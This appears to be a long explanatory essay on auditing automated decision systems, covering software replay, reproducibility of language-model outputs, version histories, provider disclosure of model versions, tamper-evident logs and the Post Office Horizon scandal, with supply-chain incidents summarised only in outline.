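| PeerReview: average response time for an empty file-server request | 0.08 milliseconds | 1.6 milliseconds |
| PeerReview: file-server capacity, two witnesses per server | full | about one-third |
| PeerReview: traffic per machine in the email service, five witnesses | 18.0 kilobits per second | 80.5 kilobits per second |
| Accountable virtual machine: frames per second in Counterstrike | 158 | 137 |

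The extra 1.5 milliseconds comes almost entirely from creating and checking signatures, and nobody would notice it over a long-distance connection. The loss of capacity is more serious. A server with two witnesses must usually act as a witness for two others, so it does its own work and then repeats theirs. Delaying the checks until a quiet period restored almost full speed during short bursts of requests. In the game, each player's compressed log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour.

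Witnesses can also save time by replaying only parts of a log from saved copies of the machine's state. Haeberlen and colleagues warn that a fault in an unchecked part can leave the machine in a bad state that witnesses will accept as the starting point for later checks. Such spot checks work best for faults that recur and do little harm each time.

Haeberlen and colleagues also say that finding a fault afterwards is not enough if it can't be undone, as when a cash machine has paid out money. For disputes among organisations, though, theirs is probably the most complete replay system described here, because it produces evidence that the accused can't easily deny and that an innocent party can use in its defence.

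### Why language models often fail to repeat themselves

Replay depends on programs being deterministic. Programmers can usually arrange this by recording the random seed, the clock readings and the order of events. Making large language models deterministic has been surprisingly difficult.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software either takes the token with the highest score or adds some random variation before choosing. If the software always takes the highest score, or reuses a recorded seed for the random variation, the same question should produce the same answer. But Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that when Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B the same input 1,000 times, with the software always taking the highest score, they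 got 80 different answers.

The cause is the same rounding that makes it hard to reproduce a model's training. Double precision, a common format for scientific work, keeps about 16 digits. In that format:

- (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1
- 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) = 10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶ = 0

Near −10¹⁶, the numbers that the format can hold are 2 apart. So −10¹⁶ + 1 falls exactly between two of them, and the computer rounds it back to −10¹⁶.

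The order of the additions depends mostly on how many other people are using the service. Companies process many users' requests together in batches to make better use of their graphics processors. Every step in the model involves adding up long lists of numbers. When a batch is large, the processor can give each list to a single unit, which adds it from start to finish. When a batch is small, this would leave some units idle, so the software may split each list into pieces, add up the pieces separately and combine the totals.

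Rounding can make a computer get different totals from the same numbers, depending on how it groups the additions. The exact sum of 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1 is 2. A unit that adds them from left to right loses the first 1 to rounding and gets 1. If two units each add half the list, they get 10¹⁶ and −10¹⁶, which total 0. The numbers inside a language model are much less extreme, but models usually store them with far fewer digits.

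These differences are usually too small to matter. But when two tokens have almost the same score, a tiny change can make the model pick the other one and continue from there. In some models the effect is more direct. They send each token to one of several specialised parts with limited capacity, so other customers' text in the same batch can affect which part a token goes to.

An investigator who has the user's whole conversation, the exact model and the seed might therefore still get a different answer, even if nobody has tampered with anything, because the answer also depends on how busy the server was.

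Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab showed that much of this variation is avoidable. They used batch-invariant kernels, which are small programs for the graphics processor that add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. If the model, software and type of processor also stay the same, so do the results, and anyone with the same equipment can check an answer by running the model again. This method is somewhat slower because the software can no longer divide the work in whatever way suits the load. Karvonen and colleagues expect exact repetition to remain impossible where providers use different processors and their own software.

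Zero-knowledge proofs would avoid re-running the model, but they were far too slow for this in 2025. One system took 986 seconds to prepare the commitment and 803 seconds to produce the proof for a single step of Llama 2 13B, a fairly small model. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would need about 23 days for the commitments and 18 more for the proofs.

### Checking a model that won't repeat exactly

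Karvonen and colleagues' own method, DiFR, accepts small differences and looks for those too large to be rounding. Customers have practical reasons to want such checks. A comparison of companies offering the model Kimi K2 found that some matched a reference version only 61–72% of the time on rough measures of tool use. At Anthropic, a bug that stopped the software from picking the most likely tokens went unnoticed for weeks, and users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in reply.

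The provider and the checker first agree on a seed, so both add the same random variation to the token scores. The checker then runs the provider's finished answer through a trusted copy of the model. This is quicker than generating the answer again, because the model can process all the tokens at once. For each position, the checker works out which token the trusted copy would have picked, and more than 98% of the time it matches the one the provider reported.

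Where the tokens differ, the method measures by how much:

difference = (checker's token: score + variation) − (provider's token: score + variation)

If rounding changed the choice between nearly tied tokens, the difference is close to zero. It tends to be larger if the provider used another model or chose the token some other way. The checker averages the differences over many tokens and compares the result with the average from machines that run the stated model as claimed.

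A provider might save memory by storing each of the model's weights in only 4 bits, which can make the answers worse. With 300 tokens of output, DiFR distinguished such models from unaltered ones almost perfectly. It had more trouble detecting a slight increase in random variation when the provider and checker used different processors, because even an honest provider's results then differed more from the checker's.

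Anyone can use the method on an open model by asking questions with random variation switched off and comparing the replies with those from their own copy. For a closed model, the provider or someone it trusts with the weights would have to run the check.

This is good evidence about a service but much weaker evidence about a single decision. A single token usually carries too little information, so the method would give little help to someone challenging a one-word answer such as "refused". A variant needs only two tokens, but the provider must send compressed records of the model's internal calculations. These records show that the model could have processed the text but not that the model wrote it, since a dishonest provider could write the answer itself and then run it through the model to produce matching records.

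### When the rule is wrong

All these checks compare a decision with a rule that somebody has supplied. If the rule is wrong, a match shows only that the system applied the wrong rule consistently. PeerReview, for example, counts a machine as faulty if it behaves differently from the reference copy, so when the reference copy has a bug, a machine whose owner has fixed that bug counts as faulty.

The paper describes this as the difference between the letter and the spirit of the law. Suppose people share storage space and each may choose how much to contribute. Someone who contributes nothing while using everyone else's space defeats the purpose of the arrangement, but if zero is an allowed setting, replay will not detect a problem. Replay also does not detect false inputs, like the faulty travel records in the Child Benefit case.

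Kroll and colleagues say that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good or lawful. The Australian software's cancellations were unlawful, even though the software could have had all four properties that Kroll and colleagues describe. It applied one rule to everyone, its programmers had written that rule long before they could know whom it would affect, anyone with the records could have repeated the result, and chance played no part.

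Engineers also can't just ask for a complete statement of the law and prove that the program follows it. Legislators often leave laws vague because they can't agree on the details, can't foresee every case or want to see what works. Courts then fill the gaps as disputes arise. A program needs an answer for every case from its first day, so somebody must fill the gaps in advance. That may be a programmer who has no expertise in the policy and whom voters can't remove. Kroll and colleagues want agencies to publish guidance for programmers and to give software an expiry date, so that someone has to reconsider the choices in it. They leave judgements about fairness to review after the fact and decline to say which kinds of unequal treatment should count as discrimination, which they consider a question for policymakers.

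A commenter on Boing Boing made the same point about Felten's airport by writing a short selection function that ignored the key and returned "yes" for anyone with a name such as Mohammad, Patel or Khan. Officials could roll their dice honestly every morning, and every passenger who repeated the calculation in the evening would find that the officials had followed the rule. People could at least read the function and object if it were public. But Kroll and colleagues would allow secret functions for tax audits and security checks, and the proofs would still show that officials had applied the function to everyone alike. People would learn about the list of names only if a court ordered the agency to disclose it, or if someone had thought to demand proof that names made no difference.

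## Version histories: identifying what was running

Rebuilding a program or replaying its decisions requires knowing which version was in use at the time. The natural place to look is the version history, which programmers commonly keep with a tool called Git.

### How Git links one version to the next

A programmer who finishes a change saves it as a commit, a snapshot of the whole project with a note attached. Git's documentation lists what each commit contains: a hash that stands for the complete set of files, the ID of the previous commit (its parent), the author, the committer, the times at which they acted, and a message. The author wrote the change and the committer added it to the repository, the store that holds the project and its history. The commit's own ID is a hash of all this:

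commit ID = H(hash of the files, parent's ID, author and time, committer and time, message)

Each commit's ID is computed partly from its parent's ID, so commits form a chain like the entries in a PeerReview log, and changing one commit changes the ID of every later one.

Suppose an agency forgot to update its payment software when the law changed in April 2022, and two years later someone wants the history to show that it did so on time. Git commits can't be altered in place, so that person would have to replace the April 2022 commit and all the later ones with new copies, which would have different IDs. An auditor who had written down the 40-character ID of any one of those later commits would find it missing from the history, so one recorded ID is enough to reveal a change to any commit before it.

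If someone replaces a Git history, an auditor who kept no record of the old one has nothing to compare with the new one, which is just as consistent. Git logs such replacements, but only on the computer where they happened, and it may eventually delete the discarded commits.

Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, measured how often public projects alter their version histories. They used Software Heritage, an archive that visits repositories repeatedly and keeps what it finds, and looked for commits that were present on one visit and missing on the next. About 1.1% of repositories (1.22 million of 111 million) had lost at least one commit. Much of this is harmless. Some 38% of the alterations were in proposed changes, which contributors routinely tidy up before a project accepts them. But some developers had deleted private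 keys published by mistake, and others had changed the software's licence in old commits, so newcomers could no longer get the earlier version on its original terms.

The true number must be higher, because a commit that someone made and replaced between two visits does not appear in the archive. An agency's private repository usually has no such archive. Its history can count as evidence against the agency only if someone outside the team holds a copy or at least a recent commit ID.

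### The name on a commit

Even an unaltered history may be wrong about who wrote what. On 28 March 2021, two commits appeared in the source code of PHP, a programming language that many websites use. One was attributed to Rasmus Lerdorf, PHP's founder, and the other to Nikita Popov, one of its main developers, but neither man had made them. Both commits had the message "Fix typo", and together they planted a backdoor. Git lets anyone enter any name and email address as the author, as PHP.Watch's *git.php.net server compromised, move to GitHub, and delayed updates* (2021) explains. In PHP's *Changes to Git commit workflow* (2021), Popov wrote that the attackers had probably broken into the project's server rather than into either developer's account.

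Programmers can guard against this by signing commits with a private key. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion public commits. That figure overstates how many authors anyone can identify, because platforms such as GitHub use their own keys to sign changes that people make through their websites. One GitHub key covers 30 million authors. Only 0.74% of authors had signed anything with a key of their own, and Mockus found about 23,000 keys that two people apparently shared.

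A genuine signature shows that someone with the key approved the commit, but not who wrote the code, which is becoming harder to know as AI systems write more of it. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have dealt with this by separating authorship from responsibility. Every contribution needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which the contributor certifies the right to submit it. *AI Coding Assistants*, in the kernel's documentation, forbids AI agents to add this line and requires the person who submits the code to review it and take full responsibility for it.

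The kernel's rules also used to require an "Assisted-by" tag that named the AI tool and the model version. In July 2026, the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed abolishing the tag because many contributors left it out and nobody had explained what the information was for. Christian Brauner (2026) made a milder proposal to shorten the tag to "LLM". According to the accompanying message, at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting changes. Posch (2026) reported in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* that the developers had decided by October to drop the requirement. Maintainers still want to know how people produced their changes, but contributors are to put this in a covering email, which doesn't normally become part of the version history.

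LPAR's blog post *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether AI wrote the faulty code. This makes it harder to find out whether a particular model keeps making the same mistake. It matters less for accountability, because the version history still records who agreed to answer for the code, which a model's name would not show.

### Labels that move

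A commit ID is a content-addressed reference, meaning that Git computes it from the content it refers to. If the content changes, so does the ID. People find such IDs awkward and prefer nominal references like "version 45", which are labels that somebody assigns and can reassign. Git calls these labels tags.

In March 2025 an attacker compromised changed-files, a small tool that ran in the automatic builds of more than 23,000 repositories, according to Security Affairs' *GitHub Action tj-actions/changed-files was compromised in supply chain attack*. The attacker moved the tool's tags, from v1 to v45.0.7, to point to one malicious commit, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-30066* (2025). A project that requested version 45 then got code that printed its passwords and keys in the build log, where anyone could read them if the log was public. A project that requested the earlier commit by its ID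 would still have got the earlier code.

The tags were also of little use in the clean-up, because a record that a build had used version 45 didn't show which code that tag had pointed to at the time. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had to ask organisations to find every project that had used any version of the tool between 12 and 15 March (*Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files*, 2025).

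A release record can give the correct hash but the wrong name. *From Traceability to Justifiability*, by the independent researcher Rashid Azarang (2026), describes a record in which every hash was correct but the release name had been wrong 12 times in a row.

### Why the same code can behave differently

A version history shows which code existed on a given date, not which code was in use. The newest commit may have waited weeks for someone to install it, or an engineer may have fixed an urgent problem directly on the server. To close this gap, the agency has to record the ID of what it installs each time it installs something. (It also needs a reproducible build to show that the installed program came from that commit.)

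With an AI system, even a perfect record of the installed code may not be enough. Imagine that an agency uses a language model to draft replies to people whose payments have stopped. Its program looks up the claimant's history, finds the relevant page of official guidance, adds some standing instructions and sends everything to a model that another company runs. Over a month in which nobody touches the code:

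- The company replaces the model with a newer one under the same name, and the new model takes a stricter view of what counts as a reasonable excuse.
- A manager edits the instructions, which the agency keeps in a database, and removes a line about mentioning the right to appeal.
- The tool that looks up claimants' histories starts to return one year of records instead of five.
- Someone updates the guidance page.

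Any one of these could change the reply a claimant gets without changing the commit ID. An investigator who reran the right commit would be testing it with today's model, instructions, tools and guidance.

The agency has to record the whole behavioural configuration: the code, the model version, the instructions, the tools, the retrieved data and the runtime settings. Azarang accepts that a commit ID is sometimes enough. If the agency fixes the model version, keeps the instructions in the repository, never changes the tools and retrieves nothing while the program runs, then the code determines the rest. Otherwise each part needs its own hash or fixed version.

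Azarang lists in advance which parts of the test and live systems must be identical, such as the model and its instructions, and which may vary, such as the environment name. A difference in any part that must be identical blocks the release. A single hash of everything would never match, because the two systems are supposed to differ in some ways.

### What delivery platforms record

Most organisations rely on the records their platform saves instead of building their own record-keeping. In August 2026 Azarang published a survey of the documentation of 47 platforms. Twenty were services that build, test and release ordinary software, such as GitHub Actions and Jenkins. The other 27 host models or AI agents, and include Amazon Bedrock, Hugging Face and the platforms of OpenAI and Anthropic. The table shows how many platforms keep each kind of record by default, without customers having to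 switch on a separate feature.

| Recorded by default | Software delivery platforms (20) | Model-serving and agent platforms (27) |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the program or model | 5 | 7 |
| Who approved a release, and when | 13 | 8 |
| Where the release came from | 0 | 11 |
| Content-addressed identity for the whole behavioural configuration | 0 | 0 |
| Nominal version of the configuration, or most of it | no figure | 16 |

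Two of the 27 offered a partial hash of the configuration as an option. Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, came close with a hash that covers the model's weights, the system prompt (the standing instructions) and some settings, but not the server's configuration.

The 16 nominal versions are much better than nothing. Anthropic's platform for managed agents gives a new version number to each combination of model, instructions, tools and skills. But a version number is reliable only if the platform keeps its promise not to change what the number stands for, and the design of some platforms weakens that promise. Google's Vertex AI saves revisions that nobody can edit, but some of their contents are the addresses of files rather than the files themselves. On Vercel, a customer's team can change its routing rules so that another model answers, while the supposedly unchangeable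 deployment keeps its identity. Azarang also cites a study of the largest public registry of models, which found that about 41% of changes to models' weights were reflected in neither the name nor the documentation.

OpenAI, by contrast, planned to close its services for storing versioned prompts and agents on 30 November 2026 and leave customers to keep these in their own repositories. Azarang expects this to count against OpenAI when the survey is repeated. But the change could be an improvement for careful customers, because instructions in a Git repository automatically get a content-addressed reference.

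Some of these figures are more trustworthy than others. Anthropic's Claude models graded every platform twice, the second time without access to the first grades. The two rounds agreed on 150 of 188 grades (about 80%), and Azarang, the sole author, settled the disagreements. This agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent people, because two sessions with similar models may well misread a page in the same way.

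The count of zero is nevertheless fairly solid. The second round alone also found no platform with a content-addressed identity for the whole configuration, and the first round was the more generous one in all four disagreements on this point. A single counterexample would refute the finding. The count of 16 is less certain. The two rounds agreed on 21 of 27 platforms, and Azarang treats 16 as an upper limit because companies' documentation may overstate what their products do.

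### Thirty repositories

Azarang also checked whether 30 public GitHub repositories publish the evidence that their own release procedures call for. Azarang chose 15 because they had adopted attestations, signed statements that link a released file, identified by its hash, to the process that built it. The other 15 were popular projects with frequent releases.

Among the 15 adopters, five had done everything they set out to do. Their released files had hashes, the attestations for those hashes existed, and anyone could check them without even logging in. Two more had published files with hashes but no attestation that Azarang could find. Seven could not be checked, because their releases on GitHub contained only source code. The compiled programs that the attestations would describe were on other sites, which the study did not examine. (The remaining project's result was also undetermined.)

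These are not necessarily seven failures, because the attestations may be in order on the other sites. But most people would start from the release page, which describes a procedure for providing evidence and doesn't link to the evidence.

The grading here was less reliable than in the survey of platforms. The two rounds gave the same answer for the aims of 23 of the 30 projects and for the achievements of 19, though both picked out the same five successes. The seven uncheckable projects were identified only later, when an outside check found that their releases contained no compiled files, and Azarang added a rule to treat such cases as undetermined. Adding a rule after seeing the results is less worrying here than it usually is, because the rule made the projects look better and it is easy to verify whether a release contains compiled files.

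### Which model answered

An agency that rents a model can record only what the provider tells it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines how much providers disclose. It defines a silent update as a change that materially affects how a deployed system behaves and that the provider doesn't disclose. The change can be to the model's weights, the system prompt, the safety filters, the retrieved data, or the rules for choosing which model handles a request.

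They scored nine companies that offer their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21.

| What the provider does | Providers (of 9) |
|---|---|
| Gives models versioned or dated identifiers | 9 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Documents a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| Publishes which snapshot each alias currently points to | 2 |
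| Names the exact snapshot it evaluated | 1 |
| Lets outsiders verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

An alias is a name that the provider moves to newer models. Customers have been able to request `deepseek-chat` since May 2024, and over 19 months DeepSeek documented ten releases under that name. If an agency logged only the alias, its staff would have to work out from the date which model had answered. With DeepSeek they could at least try, because the company publishes release notes. Few providers document changes that don't involve a new model as thoroughly.

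Even a long report can fail to identify which version of a model was tested. OpenAI's 40-page safety report on GPT-5 gave results for `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. Customers could request a snapshot called `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, but the report didn't specify which snapshot had produced which results. Anthropic was the only provider that named the snapshot it had tested, although some of its figures were the highest scores from several internal versions.

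Even when a provider names the snapshot, customers have to take its word, because the provider's own software attaches the model name to each reply. Abraham and Bucknall think the technology for something better already exists. They point to Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models and identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents. An evaluator can record the hash and request the same deployment later. This rules out an accidental change of label, but customers without a copy of the files can't recompute the hash, so they still have to trust the host to some extent. For open models, customers could combine the hash with a statistical check such as DiFR.

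Outsiders who want to run such checks may also face legal problems. Six of the nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or forbid competing uses in language broad enough to discourage benchmarking. Cohere, which received the highest percentage score for openness, has one of the most explicit bans.

One person did all the scoring. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the providers independently, so we don't know how often two raters would agree. The paper also has at least one inconsistency, giving the number of providers that document changes in a model's behaviour as four in the text and three in the score beside it. The study covers only what companies make public. A zero in the table therefore means that outsiders can't check, but the company may still keep excellent internal records, which a court or regulator could demand.

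### What X's published code leaves out

Published code can omit parts needed to trace how a system produced its output. X, formerly Twitter, released much of the code that chooses posts for its users' timelines in 2023 and updated it in 2025. Elon Musk, its owner, said that any interested person would be able to work out "with reasonable accuracy" what the system would probably show. In November 2026, Bekavac and Mayer published an audit of the 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They worked backwards from the finished timeline through the code that produces it and found 13 points where the code relied on something X had not released.

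The ranking formula is the clearest example. For each post, a model predicts how likely the user is to like it, reply to it, share it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

All 30 weights in the release are set to 0.0, which would give every post a score of zero. The real values come from a configuration system outside the repository, and they greatly affect the scores. In 2023, for example, the weights in a companion repository counted a reply 27 times as much as a like. The release also omits the model that predicts the probabilities.

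X also uses its language model, Grok, to label posts. X can switch on four filters that remove posts Grok has labelled as spam, gore, adult content or violence. The filters are simple and anyone can read them, but the release doesn't include the model or its instructions, or define "spam". A user whose post disappeared could therefore find the line of code that removed it and still not learn why. Publishing Grok's weights and instructions would not fully solve this, because the model might label the same post differently the next time, so an auditor would need the label that X stored.

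Some of the code X published is misleading. The 2025 update left in code that the current system no longer uses, including 36 references to settings that the release doesn't define. Bekavac and Mayer avoided counting these references as further gaps by first checking which code the timeline could reach.

The version history still showed that in 2023 the program multiplied the scores of users with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for everyone else, and that this code no longer runs. The ranking model now receives the checkmark as one of its inputs. Outsiders can therefore see that X dropped an explicit rule that favoured paying users, but they can't see whether paying still helps.

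Bekavac and Mayer can't tell which settings X uses or whether it runs the published code. They did not analyse a rewritten version that X put in a separate repository in January 2026. In the repository they studied, X had made only two substantial updates after the first release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025, although Musk had said the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours. Someone investigating why a post vanished in June 2024 would find code that was 11 months old at the time.

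## Logs: recording what the system did

Source code and a version history show what a program would do with any case it received. To find out what it did with one person's case, an investigator needs a log, the list of events the system recorded as it ran. Most programmers keep logs to find faults, so a typical log is full of error codes and response times and contains little that a claimant or a court would want.

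### What a decision log should contain

Suppose the Australian payment system had kept a log meant for investigators. The entry for a job seeker who lost her payment in 2023 might have looked like this:

| Field | Imagined entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2023, 10:02 |
| Inputs | Missed appointment on 9 March; no reasonable excuse |
| Version | ID of the installed code and a hash of its settings |
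| Output | Payment cancelled; claimant may reapply after four weeks |
| Authority | The section of social security law that permits the cancellation, in the wording in force that day |
| Human interventions | Who recorded the missed appointment, what that official could see, and whether anyone reviewed the cancellation |
| Later effects | Letter sent; payment stopped; any appeal, reversal or repayment |

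Engineers are probably most likely to leave the legal authority for a decision out of the log, though in this case it might have helped the most. To record it, somebody would have had to write down which wording of the law the automatic cancellation relied on, and a reader who knew about the 2022 amendment could have seen that the wording was out of date.

Logs can easily leave out important details of human interventions. In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) imagine a hospital where an AI assistant drafts notes after each visit and doctors check them. Some months later, patients with abnormal test results are waiting too long for follow-up. Reviewers would want to know which version of the assistant was running and how often doctors had accepted its drafts with hardly any changes. They couldn't find this out from a log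 that lists only a doctor's name and the word "approved".

When the system logs an action, the action's later effects haven't happened yet. Nobody should edit old entries, so the system has to record those effects in new entries that refer back to the first. Without them, an agency that discovers a mistake may know whose payments it cancelled but not who has since appealed or got the money back.

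A log this detailed also holds personal information about the claimant, which a thief or a curious employee could misuse. Ojewale and colleagues suggest recording hashes and redacted summaries, with pointers to fuller records that fewer people can open. This protects privacy, but somebody still has to keep the fuller records, because a hash can confirm that a surviving letter is the original but can't show what a lost letter contained.

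### Hash chains and Merkle trees

An ordinary log is a file that anyone with enough access to the computer can edit. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. The simplest kind is a hash chain like those in PeerReview and Git, where each entry's hash also covers the previous entry's hash.

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is slow. A claimant who holds the latest hash and wants to confirm that the log includes her cancellation has to recompute every hash from her entry to the end, which could mean millions of hashes in a busy system.

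A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs. For a log with four entries, the calculation is:

- h₁, h₂, h₃ and h₄ are the hashes of the four entries.
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The agency publishes the root. To prove that the third entry is in the log without showing the claimant anybody else's entry, it gives her that entry and two hashes, h₄ and h₁₂. She hashes the entry to get h₃, combines h₃ with h₄ to get h₃₄, and combines h₁₂ with h₃₄ to compute a root. If it matches the published root, the entry is in the log, because it is practically impossible to find a different entry that leads to the same root.

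Doubling the number of entries adds one level to the tree and one hash to the proof. Four entries need two hashes, eight need three, and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, need 20. With 32-byte hashes, a common size, the 20-hash proof takes up 640 bytes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) compares the two methods on a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was present could take 800 megabytes with a hash chain and took about 3 kilobytes with the paper's tree.

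The log's owner can also prove, with a similarly short list of hashes, that today's tree contains everything in yesterday's tree in the same order. An auditor who saves one root a day can therefore check that the owner has not removed or changed any entries, only added new ones.

As with a Git history, both methods depend on someone outside the organisation holding an earlier hash or root.

### Missing and false entries

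Suppose the logging software records only cancellations made through the usual screen, and an official cancels a payment by changing the database directly. The log will have no entry for that cancellation, but every hash will still be correct because the hashes cover only the entries in the log. Numbering the entries doesn't help either, since an event that was never logged leaves no gap in the sequence.

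One remedy is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps, such as the bank's list of payments. Another is to block an action unless it is logged. Chrome and Safari, for example, generally reject a certificate, the digital document that confirms a website's identity, unless it comes with signed promises from the operators of public logs to include it. If a company secretly issued a false certificate for a bank's website, those browsers would reject it. A benefits agency could similarly have its payment software refuse any cancellation without a receipt from the log, although an administrator who could bypass the software could bypass the check too.

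Entries that were false when made are harder to guard against. If the official types that the claimant gave no excuse when she had been in hospital, a tamper-evident log will preserve the false statement and show that nobody has altered it since. It will do the same when software makes the mistake. In Britain, hundreds of people were convicted of crimes partly because courts accepted a computer's records of their work as accurate.

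### Horizon

The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing the Horizon accounting system in its branches in 1999. Fujitsu supplied and ran it. Subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who run branches, entered each sale, deposit and withdrawal. Horizon used these entries to calculate how much cash and stock the branch should have. The subpostmaster then counted what was there, and the system showed any difference as a shortfall or a surplus.

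A shortfall in Horizon was therefore the result of a subtraction. Someone might have taken money, given a customer the wrong change or typed the wrong amount, or the software might have added up the transactions incorrectly. The Post Office generally treated the shortfall as the subpostmaster's debt.

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, a High Court judge, ruled on Horizon's reliability in a case that 555 claimants, most of them subpostmasters, had brought against the Post Office. His judgment examined a long list of faults, including these four:

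| Fault | What went wrong | Known extent |
|---|---|---|
| Callendar Square | Terminals in a branch stopped sharing data, so the same transfer could go through twice | About 30 branches |
| Receipts and payments mismatch | A branch's accounts appeared to balance while a discrepancy remained in central records | About 60 branches |
| Suspense account | Old discrepancies from 2010 reappeared in later years' accounts | 14 branches |
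| Dalmellington | A screen froze, and each further press of a key recorded the same delivery of cash again | 112 suspected cases over five years |

At Dalmellington, Scotland, a subpostmaster moved £8,000 in cash and Horizon recorded it four times, which left her £24,000 short. Each of the four entries would have passed any test for tampering. Fujitsu kept a separate archive of branch transactions and used checksums, which work much like hashes, to detect changes to it. The checksums could show that the data had not changed since reaching the archive, but not whether the cash had moved four times.

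The judge also found that Fujitsu's staff could insert, change or delete transaction data in the original version of Horizon, which ran until 2010, without the subpostmaster knowing. Some of the entries they inserted looked as though someone in the branch had made them. The Post Office had publicly denied for years that Fujitsu could do this, and admitted it only during the lawsuit. Until July 2015, the logs recorded when Fujitsu's most privileged users signed in and out but not what they changed.

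Defendants knew little of this. In October 2010 Seema Misra, who had run a branch in Surrey, stood trial for stealing about £74,000. Her defence had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data. The jury heard about the Callendar Square fault, but nobody told the defence about the receipts and payments mismatch. A report on the mismatch had reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers days before the trial, and a note of an earlier meeting about it recorded the risk that publicity could affect continuing court cases. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant.

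In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer who had given expert evidence for it, had failed to disclose faults he knew about. The Post Office then started weekly meetings to collect reports of problems with Horizon. The next month Clarke wrote again because he had heard of an instruction to shred the minutes.

Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, puts the reported total at more than 900 convictions for theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015, compared with 90 in the preceding 11 years. The Post Office brought most of the cases itself, so it was at once the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The increase, which no single branch's log could have shown, should have made someone ask whether subpostmasters had suddenly become dishonest or the new software was wrong.

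The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. It held that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose had made the prosecutions "an affront to the conscience of the court" wherever Horizon's data had been essential. In many of these cases the Post Office had not obtained the archived transaction data. Appeals were slow, and many people never brought one. On 24 May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland at once. The act excluded cases that the Court of Appeal had already decided. Scotland passed its own act soon afterwards.

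### The presumption that computers work

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that if a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, whoever relies on its output must then prove that it was working. To show a possible fault, though, a defendant usually needs records that the other side holds.

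The law used to put the burden on the party relying on computer evidence. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a court could not admit a computer's document as evidence of what it stated unless someone showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the contents. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in the data people typed in, a description that doesn't fit the Dalmellington fault. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the presumption replaced it in 2000, just as Horizon was spreading through the branches.

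Section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. Courts had made it easy to satisfy, and in 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. The Post Office could have called a Fujitsu employee to say the same about Horizon, as it did at Misra's trial. Proper disclosure of the known faults would have helped defendants more, with or without section 69. But a prosecutor who has to prove that a system works must at least ask its engineers what has gone wrong with it.

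In January 2025 the ministry asked for views on changing the presumption. It wanted any reform to cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and to leave out evidence that a device only records. It counted breathalyser readouts as recorded evidence, along with text messages and photographs, which is strange because a breathalyser calculates its result. The ministry's reason for caution is more convincing. Digital material appears in so many prosecutions that a strict rule could force courts to hear evidence about how every phone and speed camera works.

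The Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues for urgent reform. It mentions a bug in the courts' computer system, revealed in August 2025, that made evidence disappear or seem to disappear.

The consultation closed in April 2025. No reform had followed by February 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to reinstate section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), which reproduces the official record. She withdrew it and proposed a milder one in March. The new amendment would have abolished the presumption but still let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

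In the March debate, according to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot said that a letter from the minister had described much stricter practice abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a statutory procedure for authenticating such evidence. He noted that these countries' criminal courts had not stopped functioning. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant could challenge a system without proper access to it, the difficulty Misra had faced. Lord Beamish pointed out that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, an older accounting program that ran from floppy disks.

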